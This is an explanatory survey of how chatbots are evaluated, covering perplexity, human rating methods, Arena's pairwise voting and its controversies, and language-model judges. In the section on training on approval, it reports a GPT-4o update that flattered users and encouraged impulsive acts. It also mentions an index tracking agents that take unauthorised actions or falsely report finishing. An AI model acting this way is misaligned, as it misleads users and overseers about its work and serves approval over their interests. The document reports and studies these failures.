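A developer using perplexity to choose between models would pick the one with 85% accuracy over the one with 90%, because the more accurate model is too underconfident. The same developer would reject the most accurate model, because it is so confident in its rare mistakes that they greatly raise its perplexity. That model resembles one trained for many epochs of instruction tuning. Real models vary their confidence from one answer to the next, so the curves illustrate the problem without predicting how often it occurs.

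To see whether perplexity can improve during training without better accuracy, Veličković and colleagues saved a small Transformer every 100 steps while it learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of −0.94 with accuracy, measured by F1 score. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so versions with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate, and the most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities. Meena's correlation between perplexity and human ratings, like the −0.94 correlation, came from a test on the same kind of data that the model had trained on, in this case conversations.

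### Generative perplexity

Test-set perplexity, the measure discussed so far, is computed on text that people wrote. Generative perplexity is computed on text that the model under test generates, using probabilities from a second model, usually a version of GPT-2.

The perplexity of a model's own output is easy to confuse with its perplexity on a test set. Rudd and colleagues call perplexity a very loose predictor of practical performance, citing a fluent but nonsensical answer that claims the Apollo 11 mission improved airline safety. The model that wrote this answer might well give it a high probability, which is a good objection to scoring a model's own output but not to test-set perplexity.

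Researchers use generative perplexity mostly for diffusion language models, which start from a blank or scrambled text and fill in many tokens at once. For these models the exact probability of a text is usually too hard to compute, so researchers can't use test-set perplexity. Franca and Tong (2026) show in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that a program gets the best possible score by always printing the one text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability. This program scores better than even a perfect copy of the scoring model, because the copy's texts would vary.

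Franca and Tong also built generators that involve no training. One prints the 400 most common tokens of a web-text collection in order of frequency and repeats the list until it has 1,024 tokens. Its generative perplexity is 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text and lower than that of 11 of the 12 trained models. This is presumably because the scoring model can easily predict the list once it repeats. Researchers often report the variety of words within each text as a safeguard, but the repeated list scores higher on that measure than real text does.

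They also asked nine people to compare the openings of texts from the 12 trained models, and kept 300 judgements. CoBit-M, the model with the best generative perplexity, came ninth. For the other models, the measure did much better than the paper's title suggests. Across all 12, the published scores give a Spearman correlation of 0.66 between generative perplexity and the human ranking, about the same as for the language model that Franca and Tong recommend as a judge (0.67). Without CoBit-M, the correlation for generative perplexity is 0.89. These figures are rough because there were so few judgements, and each rater saw only 35 words of a text. Still, generative perplexity seems to work tolerably on ordinary models and to fail badly on one that, like CoBit-M, tends to produce nearly the same text again and again.

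In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) compared DiDi-Instruct, a diffusion model built to write good text in few steps, with MDLM, an older and simpler one. With 16 steps each, DiDi-Instruct's generative perplexity was lower by a factor of 4.6, but a language model judging the texts blind gave both the same average quality score. In the seven other comparisons, DiDi-Instruct again had lower generative perplexity, but the judge preferred MDLM. The researchers read the texts and found that DiDi-Instruct often repeated whole chunks of sensible sentences. A repeated chunk is fluent and very easy to predict the second time, which would explain the low perplexity, though they did not test this separately.

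Changing only how MDLM sampled its tokens had a similar effect. With 1,024 steps, a slightly lower temperature and coarser random numbers reduced its generative perplexity from 107.1 to 21.8, while judged quality rose only slightly, from 5.15 to 5.47 out of 10. Lowering the temperature also made the model worse at predicting held-out text. Amin and colleagues explain that it can still help because a model that fills in two blanks at once may combine "New" from one city's name with "Angeles" from another's, and a lower temperature makes such mismatches rarer.

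Neither study rated conversation. Both used general web text written without any prompt, and Amin and colleagues relied on language models as judges.

### The case for pretraining loss

Developers nevertheless watch the loss closely during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad collection of text, and they have good reason to. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of different sizes, trained with several methods for stretching a limited supply of text. When average accuracy on five language tests was plotted against validation loss, all the models fell on a single curve, so a developer could have predicted a model's accuracy from its loss alone, whatever its size or training method.

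They measured the loss in bits per byte of raw text, which avoids most of the problem of differing vocabularies. For harder tests, such as maths problems, they plotted the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy, because models of this size almost never solve the problems. The second curve is weaker evidence because it compares one kind of prediction with another.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) is a stricter test, because it chose training methods by validation loss alone and looked at the benchmarks only at the end. Its best combination of models beat the best conventionally trained model by more than 9% on average across three sets of science and common-sense questions.

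Loss is also much steadier than test scores. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that accuracy on a single test varies widely from one saved version of a model to the next, particularly for small models. Every token of the validation text contributes to the loss, and a slightly better prediction lowers it even if the model would still pick the wrong answer. A developer can therefore detect a small improvement long before it shows up in accuracy, let alone in human ratings.

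The relationship is looser between models with nearly the same loss. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven models trained with altered copies of the text had lower loss than the ordinary one and were more accurate on average, but the one with the lowest loss was not the most accurate. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, and then fine-tuned the models, which is closer to how developers make a chatbot. For one model with a billion parameters, the usual setting gave a pretraining loss of 2.609, and two stronger settings gave 2.621 and 2.706. After fine-tuning, the two models with higher loss performed noticeably better.

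## Five rating methods tried on the same chatbots

Developers who cannot rely on perplexity or BLEU use human ratings instead, but the rating method can greatly change the result. Smith and colleagues at Facebook tried five methods on four versions of BlenderBot. The standard version has 2.7 billion parameters. Two others are the same size, but one has no minimum reply length and the other has no fine-tuning. The fourth is fine-tuned and has 90 million parameters. They compared the standard version with each of the others to see how well each method detected differences in reply length, fine-tuning or size.

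### What the raters did

In every conversation between a person and a chatbot, a crowd worker played a character described in two sentences, opened with "Hi!" and exchanged six messages with the chatbot. Raters said which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation, which sounded more human, and which was more interesting.

For the single-model ratings, a worker talked to one chatbot and marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting. At the end, the worker scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on each of these qualities.

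For pairwise ratings per reply, the worker saw replies from two chatbots to every message, picked the better one and wrote a short reason. Both chatbots then continued the conversation from the chosen reply. This makes the test easier for the chatbots than ordinary use, because the worker has usually removed a chatbot's worst replies before it has to continue from them.

The other two methods are ACUTE-Eval comparisons of finished conversations, one using conversations with people and the other using self-chats.

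### How the method changed the result

The table shows the percentage of contests that the standard version won. The single-model methods don't compare chatbots directly, so Smith and colleagues simulated contests by randomly drawing a rating for each chatbot and counting how often the standard version's was higher.

| Standard version against | Question | Pairwise, per reply | Pairwise, whole conversation | Pairwise, self-chat | Single, per reply | Single, whole conversation |
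|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | Preference | 74 | 77 | 82 | 55 | 58 |
| | Humanness | 79 | 77 | 83 | 52 | 59 |
| | Interestingness | 84 | 85 | 73 | 60 | 65 |
| 90 million parameters | Preference | 49 | 56 | 55 | 59 | 60 |
| | Humanness | 54 | 61 | 55 | 52 | 66 |
| | Interestingness | 55 | 59 | 57 | 55 | 64 |
| No fine-tuning | Preference | 93 | 70 | 66 | 64 | 71 |
| | Humanness | 93 | 54 | 61 | 62 | 73 |
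| | Interestingness | 85 | 59 | 64 | 60 | 70 |

The methods' results differ most on how human the model without fine-tuning seems compared with the standard version. Workers who chose between replies during a conversation favoured the standard version 93% of the time, while workers who read finished conversations favoured it only 54% of the time.

Part of this gap comes from the way the researchers counted. The 93% is the share of conversations in which the standard version won at least three of the last five replies. If they had counted each reply separately and included the first, the figure would have been 81%, still far above 54%. Taking the majority of replies exaggerates a lead, just as majority voting among raters does.

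Smith and colleagues suggest that the model without fine-tuning often gave replies that made little sense in context. People notice this immediately when they are talking to a chatbot but may miss it when reading two transcripts. The single-model ratings of whole conversations fit this explanation, because those raters had also talked to the chatbot and their ratings gave the standard version a 73% win rate on humanness.

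When the chatbots differed in reply length, the pairwise methods showed a large difference in preference (74% to 82%) and the single-model methods a small one (55% to 58%). Workers who saw only one chatbot called 70% of the standard version's replies engaging, and 71% of the replies from the version without a minimum length. The researchers think people notice length mainly when they see two chatbots side by side. The workers' reasons support this, since those who picked the standard version often used words like "information", "detailed" and "longer", while those who picked the other often wrote "simple", "short" or "direct".

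The pairwise methods may not have done better here. Smith and colleagues expected the standard version to be the best of the four and treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive method. But if raters reward length, a method that makes length more visible will magnify that bias. The single-model raters also talked to one chatbot at a time, as most users do.

No method found a convincing difference between the large and the small model. The win rates ranged from 49% to 66%, and the highest came from the single-model ratings of whole conversations. Workers preferred the large model's first reply only 26% of the time, probably because it said "Hi" or "Hello" less often than the small one. The researchers therefore left the first reply out of the pairwise results in the table, and the first two replies out of the per-reply single-model results. They chose the cut-offs that separated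 the chatbots best, so the methods would probably look somewhat less sensitive on new data.

In the pairwise test per reply, win rates were usually similar whichever of the three questions raters answered, so a high humanness score may mean little more than that raters liked the chatbot. Workers who rated a single chatbot distinguished more clearly between the qualities, calling 70% of the standard version's replies human-like but only 44% interesting. They saw all three questions together, which may have prompted them to think about the differences.

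### Drift, recency and cost

Single-model scores depended strongly on the day they were collected. Smith and colleagues attribute this to changes in who was working on the crowdsourcing site, so they had all four chatbots rated at the same time. A developer who compares a new chatbot's score with one from last month may therefore be measuring a change in the raters. Pairwise ratings largely avoid this problem because the same rater judges both chatbots.

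The researchers also divided each method's ratings into blocks of 45 minutes of work and calculated the win rate in each block. The standard deviation of the win rate between blocks was 6 to 9 percentage points for self-chat comparisons, depending on the pair of chatbots, and 14 to 16 points for single-model ratings of whole conversations. For pairwise ratings per reply, it was 8 to 11 points when every reply counted separately. It rose to 13 to 24 points when only the winner of each conversation counted, so the counting rule that produced the 93% also made the result less stable.

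Smith and colleagues used a regression to predict the final score from the worker's marks for each of the six replies. Later replies tended to have more influence, so a chatbot that starts badly and finishes well will probably score higher than one that does the reverse. This may be a recency effect, with people remembering the end of a conversation best. It could also be reasonable to give later replies more weight, since a contradiction or a repeated question can only appear once there is something to contradict or repeat.

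Comparing one pair of chatbots on one question took an average of 5.7 hours of work with the reply-by-reply pairwise method and 6.0 hours with whole conversations. The single-model test took 4.4 hours per chatbot and covered all three questions at once, so rating four chatbots takes about 18 hours. Three pairwise comparisons on all three questions take about 52 hours with the reply-by-reply method, and comparing all six possible pairs would take twice that.

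These totals do not show which method reaches a given level of certainty fastest. The time each method needed to reach a statistically significant result depended roughly on its win rates, so the best method varied with the chatbots being compared. Mixing the two kinds of pairwise ratings worked reasonably well on each comparison but was not the best on all of them. Having compared only three pairs of closely related chatbots, Smith and colleagues did not recommend a single method for all uses.

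### Why small differences need many ratings

If 20 raters compare two chatbots and 15 prefer the first, the result is significant at the usual 5% level, because a split at least this uneven would occur only 4% of the time if raters had no real preference. An 11 to 9 split, a win rate of 55%, would not be significant, because a split at least that uneven would occur 82% of the time by chance.

The reason is that chance variation shrinks slowly. If raters have no preference, the share of votes for one chatbot has a standard deviation of

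0.5 / √n

where *n* is the number of ratings. For 20 ratings this is 11 percentage points. A win rate of 75% is 25 points from an even split, more than twice the standard deviation, but a win rate of 55% is only 5 points away. For 5 points to be twice the standard deviation, the evaluator needs 400 ratings.

Even 400 ratings would often be too few, since the observed win rate may fall below the true one. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, an evaluator needs about 30 ratings if the true win rate is 75%, and about 780 if it is 55%. The second case needs about 25 times as many ratings because the lead over an even split is a fifth as large, 5 percentage points instead of 25. Facebook's whole-conversation comparisons produced about 54 ratings an hour. At that rate, 30 ratings take just over half an hour and 780 take more than 14 hours.

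This calculation assumes that the ratings are independent, but often they are not. A worker who chooses between replies gives six ratings in one conversation, and the same topic and personal taste influence all six. Whole-conversation comparisons have a similar problem. Ten conversations with each chatbot can be paired in 100 ways, but 100 ratings of those pairs still provide little evidence of how the chatbots behave outside these 20 conversations.

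Some recent studies are large enough to detect small differences. *HEART* (2026) compares replies from 16 language models with human replies in emotional-support conversations. It collected 42,000 pairwise judgements, about 2,600 per model.

### Repeating a whole experiment

More ratings do not help if the raters are careless. The organisers of ConvAI2 had to discard their volunteers' ratings because of carelessness. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, developed a method to identify careless raters and then ran their whole experiment twice to see whether the results held.

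Each worker on Mechanical Turk had six conversations, in random order, and sent at least ten messages in each. Five were with real chatbots, and one was with a deliberately bad chatbot that picked random replies from its training data and replaced some of the words, producing lines such as "I do not have a job. I have broken have a job." After each conversation, the worker rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with seven statements, for example that the chatbot was fun or that it kept repeating itself.

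Ji and colleagues kept a worker's ratings only if they were significantly lower for the bad chatbot than for the others. A common alternative is to include a conversation known to be good and check that workers rate it highly, but a worker who gives everything a high score would pass that check. Their test also allows for differences in taste, because workers do not have to agree with anyone else. In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed, and in the second, 139 of 248 did.

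The next step was to correct for strict and generous raters by standardising the scores:

standardised score = (rating − worker's average) / worker's standard deviation

A generous worker with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10 might give a chatbot 80. A strict worker with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 20 might give it 50. Both ratings become +1, because each is one standard deviation above the worker's own average.

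The test covered ten chatbots, five designs each with and without a persona. Their average scores in the two runs had a Pearson correlation of 0.969, which is high considering that the workers chose their own topics. Standardisation made little difference, since the raw scores already correlated at 0.959. Each chatbot had talked to both strict and generous workers, so most of the differences between workers presumably averaged out. The screening probably mattered more. Pairs of workers who failed it agreed little better than chance, while correlations between pairs who passed were most often 0.6 to 0.7.

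Six of the chatbots scored clearly above the other four in both runs, and this gap alone produces a high correlation between the runs. Among those six, the published averages give a correlation of 0.82, which is still good but leaves more doubt about the order of similar chatbots. Ratings of how robotic a chatbot seemed were the least repeatable, with a correlation of 0.65. As with the repeated tests of Meena, a second run cannot reveal a bias that all the workers share.

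Each run cost less than $250, partly because workers earned only about $1.50 an hour. They received 99 cents for six conversations, which took about 40 minutes in total.

Ji and colleagues also used their ratings to test automatic metrics. BLEU-4 had a correlation of −0.88 with the human scores, so people generally liked the chatbots with higher BLEU scores less. This is probably because the better-rated designs pick replies from a stored collection, and a stored reply seldom matches the wording of the reference.

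### Marking specific faults

A developer cannot learn what to fix from an overall score, even a reliable one. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) instead asked raters to read each conversation and mark every chatbot reply for 16 behaviours, such as contradicting itself, ignoring the user or showing a lack of empathy. Students held 400 conversations, of about 30 messages each, with four chatbots, two of which were later versions of BlenderBot.

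The raters first practised on three conversations with known answers, and only those who did well on the third could continue. Most Mechanical Turk workers failed, so Finch and colleagues hired experienced raters from another company at about $20 an hour.

About 15 to 20% of the replies contradicted common sense, or two to three in a typical conversation of 15 replies. Around 10% ignored what the user had said, and between 5 and 15%, depending on the chatbot, lacked empathy or misread the user's emotions. Fewer than 1% were hard to understand. A developer can act on these figures much more easily than on an average rating of 3.5.

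Most of the fault labels also had higher inter-rater agreement than the scales or pairwise choices. To compare how sensitive the methods were, Finch and colleagues counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots each could tell apart at the 5% level:

| Method | Minutes per conversation or pair | Pairs separated on consistency | Pairs separated on overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault labels | 15.2 | 5 (self-contradiction) | – |
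| 1–5 scale, every reply | 19.9 | 2 | 4 |
| 1–5 scale, whole conversation | 2.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Pairwise, whole conversation | 4.4 | 1 | 1 |

Pairwise comparison did worst here, although it had easily detected the difference in reply length at Facebook. That difference was unusually visible, and the raters in this study could also answer "neither". The study favours the fault labels because it gave each method the same number of conversations, not the same amount of rater time. A rater could score five whole conversations on a scale of 1 to 5 in the time it takes to mark the faults in one. The labels also provide about 15 data points per conversation, which the statistical test treats as independent.

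Finch and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that rating whole conversations on a 1–5 scale is perhaps the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, and they recommend using the fault labels alongside it.

Marking every reply is slow, so researchers soon tried to automate it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) had ChatGPT-3.5 apply nine of the labels, and it often did better than specialised classifiers but worse than people. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) had GPT-4.1 check about 36,000 simulated conversations in six languages for similar faults. They then had people rate 600 of the conversations and found that language models still could not reliably recognise a lack of empathy, common sense or relevance.

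Fault labels also become less efficient as chatbots improve. By GPT-4.1's labels, the most accurate chatbot in *MEDAL* gave false information in 2.7% of its conversations. A sample of 100 conversations would contain about three examples, too few to distinguish that chatbot from a slightly better one.

### What an average can hide

An average over a whole conversation also doesn't show whether a chatbot gets better or worse as it goes on. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) examined this in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, using a training exercise in which the user negotiates a software contract with a supplier. A scriptwriter had written the supplier's 23 replies, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on similar scripts wrote an alternative to each. Each of the 38 participants saw about half of the exchanges, chose the better reply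 in each pair, and later rated both replies on six qualities.

Lu and colleagues report that the model's replies matched the human ones on average for five of the six qualities, and were better at using the background information. Over the course of the conversation, however, the ratings of the human replies rose while those of the model's declined. For overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, their regression gives

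model's rating − human rating = 0.008 − 0.029 × turn

The claim about averages appears to be a mistake. It relies on the first number, 0.008, which is the estimated difference at the start of the conversation. The published standard errors show that the turns were not counted from the middle. The model is 0.34 points behind at turn 12, halfway through, and 0.66 behind at turn 23. The participants' choices are consistent with this, since most of them preferred the human reply in 20 of the 23 exchanges.

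The model's decline is also smaller than the paper suggests. The human replies gained 0.027 points per turn while the model's lost only 0.002, so the gap grew almost entirely because the human replies improved. An average over the whole conversation would still hide this pattern, because it would show a moderate gap even though there was almost none at the start.

Some individual replies show what went wrong. When the user asked for compensation, the scripted supplier offered a free consultant for two weeks, while the model wrote "We can't give discounts." Only 5% of participants preferred the model's reply. Later, when the two sides were discussing a 14% price increase, the model offered "a 14% discount". But 68% preferred the model's reply at turn 19.

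Everybody rated the same script, so the trend may be specific to this negotiation rather than true of long conversations in general. The human replies may have improved because the scripted supplier began to make concessions. The result again depended on the method, as the ratings showed a clear trend over the turns but the choices between replies did not (p = 0.50).

Lu and colleagues then tested whether a language model could replace the participants. Without examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave overall ratings that correlated at 0.52 with the human ones. The correlation was 0.63 for human-written replies and zero for Llama's. After the researchers showed Gemini six examples with human ratings, the correlation across all replies rose to 0.66. They used this version to rate three further scripts, where the gap again seemed to widen, though not quite significantly (p = 0.067).

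Whole conversations are harder for such judges. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) collected 200 spoken conversations about booking or changing a flight, some with AI systems and some with human agents. When people compared two conversations, they agreed with one another 84% of the time on which agent had done the task better and 87% on which sounded more human. The best language models matched the human verdict 65% of the time on the task and 67% on humanness. Always choosing the shorter conversation would have matched it 65% and 60% of the time. The judges were open-weight models with at most 30 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better. When comparing long conversations between strangers, two of the models picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time.

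## Public voting between chatbots

Studies that pay participants to hold conversations usually compare a handful of chatbots once. Since April 2023, a public website has collected pairwise comparisons from anyone who wants to make them. The site began as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site's original design.

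A visitor types a prompt on any subject and sees replies from two unnamed chatbots side by side. The visitor can go on talking to both before voting for one, declaring a tie or marking both as bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed don't count towards the rankings. The site also discards conversations in which a user asks the chatbots who they are.

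In January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, covering some 50 models. It later became LMArena and, in early 2026, Arena. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had more than 82 million votes by the middle of that year and over 10 million visitors a month. Arena makes money by selling evaluations, including to developers of the kind of models it ranks. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this business had reached $100 million a year. By October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026).

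### From votes to ratings

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The model gives each chatbot a single number R and assumes that the difference between two chatbots' numbers determines how often one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is 0.56, A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes that pick a winner. Conversely, a win rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points.

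| Lead in points | 20 | 50 | 100 | 191 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected win rate | 53% | 57% | 64% | 75% | 91% |

(Chiang and colleagues write the formula with *e* instead of 10 and without the 400. One unit in their version is about 174 points.)

A program searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. It does this by minimising the average negative log-probability of the votes. Perplexity is calculated from the same quantity, but for words instead of votes.

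The Bradley-Terry model accounts for the strength of each chatbot's opponents, whereas a plain win percentage would favour a chatbot that happened to meet weak ones. The model can also compare chatbots that have never met. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A's lead over B and B's lead over C add up to 382 rating points, so A should beat C 90% of the time.

That prediction assumes that one number describes a chatbot on every kind of question, which is only roughly true. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, a weaker model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, equivalent to a lead of nearly 590 points, and 53.3% of those on film recommendations, equivalent to a lead of 23 points. Film recommendations, on which the two models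 were practically equal, are much closer to the small talk for which researchers built Meena and BlenderBot.

Ratings also have a margin of error, which is about ±22 points after 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, but some of its smaller rankings use far fewer. In December 2025, one ranking on LMArena's *Text Arena* page had a Baidu model in first place with 1503 points and a margin of ±47, based on only 179 votes. The model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th. The model in tenth place had 1469 points, so the leader's expected win rate against it was 55%.

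### What voters bring and what they miss

Visitors to Arena ask about whatever they need or find interesting. When Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic, they found 600 groups, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest held only 1% of the prompts. No fixed list of conversation openings has that variety. The method also works well when new models keep appearing, since each new model needs votes against only some of the others.

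Another advantage of choosing between two replies is that the stronger model's share of wins can stay steady even as voters become harder to please. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes between models that had not changed since their release. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

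People's standards had risen, probably because better models had come out in the meantime. The rise appeared even when the same person, identified imperfectly by internet address, voted on the same pair of models again. It remained after Chen and colleagues allowed for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. A developer who asked users to rate an unchanged chatbot out of five would have concluded that it was getting worse. Smith and colleagues saw a similar but faster drift in single-model ratings, from one day to the next. Such drift is a good argument for pairwise comparison.

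Arena doesn't define "better" for its voters, whereas the raters in the Meena study had a definition of a sensible reply, even if they applied it roughly. One person may vote for the more accurate reply and another for the funnier one, and the rating combines their votes. The voters are also self-selected, and Chiang and colleagues expect most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models.

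The conversations are also short. In the data up to January 2024, they averaged 1.3 turns, with about 95 tokens in each prompt and 269 in each reply. A chatbot that contradicts itself or repeats its jokes after ten turns would therefore seldom lose a vote over it. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its chats with a single model into contests between two models partway through, and since May it has counted the votes from these contests. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these contests follow earlier conversation and tend to involve longer and harder prompts. This should help, though voters still compare only the two models' next replies.

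Few voters check facts. To see how much this matters, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students looked up the claims in each answer, spending three to five minutes per battle. Voters agreed with these experts between 73% and 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time for one pair of models and 90% for the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to voters' mistakes and overlooked factual errors, but consider the votes to be of decent quality.

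The agreement percentages are weak evidence that a single vote is right, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles whether voters or experts judged them. Voters preferred it to the weakest model, Llama-2-13b, 81.2% of the time, and one expert did so 89.4% of the time. Leaving ties aside, two people choosing at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time, and the actual agreement was 72.8%. Voters and experts did pick the same overall winner, but voters saw a smaller gap. Their 81.2% corresponds to a lead of 254 points, and the expert's 89.4% to one of 370.

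### Length, formatting and the statistical correction

The minimum reply length that helped BlenderBot would probably help on Arena too. Users chose the longer answer in 65.1% of Chang and colleagues' Arena requests, which corresponds to a lead of 108 rating points.

Formatting seems to matter less than length. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), researchers at LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, estimated the effects of length, lists, headings and bold type together and found that length had by far the largest effect.

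They also introduced a correction called style control. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model for differences in style, here shown for length alone:

effective lead = R_A − R_B + β × (difference in length)

The program estimates β and the ratings together from the votes. It can do so because the same chatbot writes replies of different lengths and wins more often with some lengths than with others. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which would normally give A a 70-point lead, but A's replies are usually twice as long. If the program estimates from votes across the site that this difference in length is worth 70 points by itself, the corrected ratings of A and B are equal.

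The style correction treats padding and useful detail the same way, so if better chatbots write longer answers because they cover more, it removes part of the advantage they earned. It also removes only the effects that someone measured, and these can vary with the task. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style had different effects in its ranking of chatbots that search the web, and it went back to the uncorrected model for that ranking while it studied them.

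The same method also works for biases unrelated to style. In chats that Arena had turned into contests, users favoured the reply on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, perhaps because the new reply continued in a familiar manner. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical model in May 2026. Arena also removes some votes before the calculation. It limits how often the most common prompts can count, which discards about 10% of votes, and excludes users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

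### The dispute over private testing

Companies can also affect their own ratings by choosing which results the public sees. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million battles and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4. The site did not require companies to publish every version's results, so a company could release the version with the best score and withhold the other scores.

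Choosing the best of several versions raises scores even if all the versions are equally good. With a margin of error of ±22 points, the standard deviation of each score is about 11. The best of 27 equal versions will on average score about 22 points, or two standard deviations, too high by luck alone. Singh and colleagues simulated a larger gain of roughly 100 points from testing ten versions. Luck would account for only about 17 of those points, so most of the gain depends on real differences in how well the versions please voters. Choosing the best one is then ordinary product development, except that smaller competitors may not get the same chance.

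Singh and colleagues also object to how the site distributed its votes and prompts. They estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. The data are valuable because developers can train on them. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts. This result weakens the idea that fresh questions from users protect a ranking against training for the test, though it doesn't establish how much the model's rating on the live site would have risen.

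LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies any favouritism, arguing that any company can submit as many versions as the site has capacity for and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. LMSYS (2024) had also published a policy that let companies test unreleased models anonymously, withdraw them and receive the results in private. But the policy described the procedure for only one model and gave readers little reason to expect that a company might enter 27.

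LMArena also points out that two entries of the same model scored 1069 and 1054, with overlapping margins of error. The statistical point is correct, but it doesn't resolve the complaint, because a company that can enter the same model twice and publish the higher score benefits from the random variation between the two scores.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The critics disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after one of these models seemed to appear in too few battles. They asked the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

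Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions before release and receive the results privately. But since September 2025, Arena has marked a score from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. The new votes remove the part of the score that was due to luck, since a lucky version is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. They don't remove the advantage a company gains by choosing the version that voters like best. A company whose score appears on the leaderboard before the model's release must also confirm in writing that the public model will be identical to the one it tested.

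### Training on approval

Choosing the version that users like best is a mild form of training on their approval. OpenAI went further in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, but withdrew it within days. The updated model had begun to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models to increase a combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to press thumbs-up for replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account doesn't show how much of the harm came from the feedback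 signal.

OpenAI released the new model even though some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The automatic evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery. User approval was unlikely to expose the problem, because the training had itself increased that approval. Similarly, BlenderBot's raters had no reason to penalise it for agreeing implausibly with users.

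An Arena vote differs from a thumbs-up in that it compares two replies from unnamed models, but both record what someone thinks within moments of reading a reply, before the effects of any bad advice are known. Arena has started to supplement votes with other evidence, including an Alignment Index introduced in October 2026. The index measures how often models that carry out tasks for users take unauthorised actions, attribute things to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished.

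### Language models as judges

Developers who can't wait for thousands of votes often use a language model as a judge instead. They give it the user's prompt and two replies, and it picks the better one. Many judges favour the reply in a particular position, so careful evaluators run each comparison twice, with the replies in the opposite order the second time. A judge doesn't need a reference reply, as BLEU does, or ratings collected specifically to train it, as the trained metric ADEM does.

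Researchers test a judge by comparing its choices with people's. Chiang and colleagues did this with GPT-4 on the battles that their experts had re-judged. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 75.6% of the time and with the experts 76% to 81% of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with the experts. These rates are less impressive than they look because the battles were lopsided. In those between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b, a judge that always chose GPT-4-Turbo would have matched the voters about 81% of the time.

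Newer results depend heavily on what is being judged. Reward models, which are similar to judges, matched users' choices on about 77% of Chang and colleagues' Arena requests in 2025, while the best judges in Züfle and colleagues' 2026 study of flight-booking conversations reached at most 67%. A judge that does well on single answers may therefore do poorly on whole conversations.

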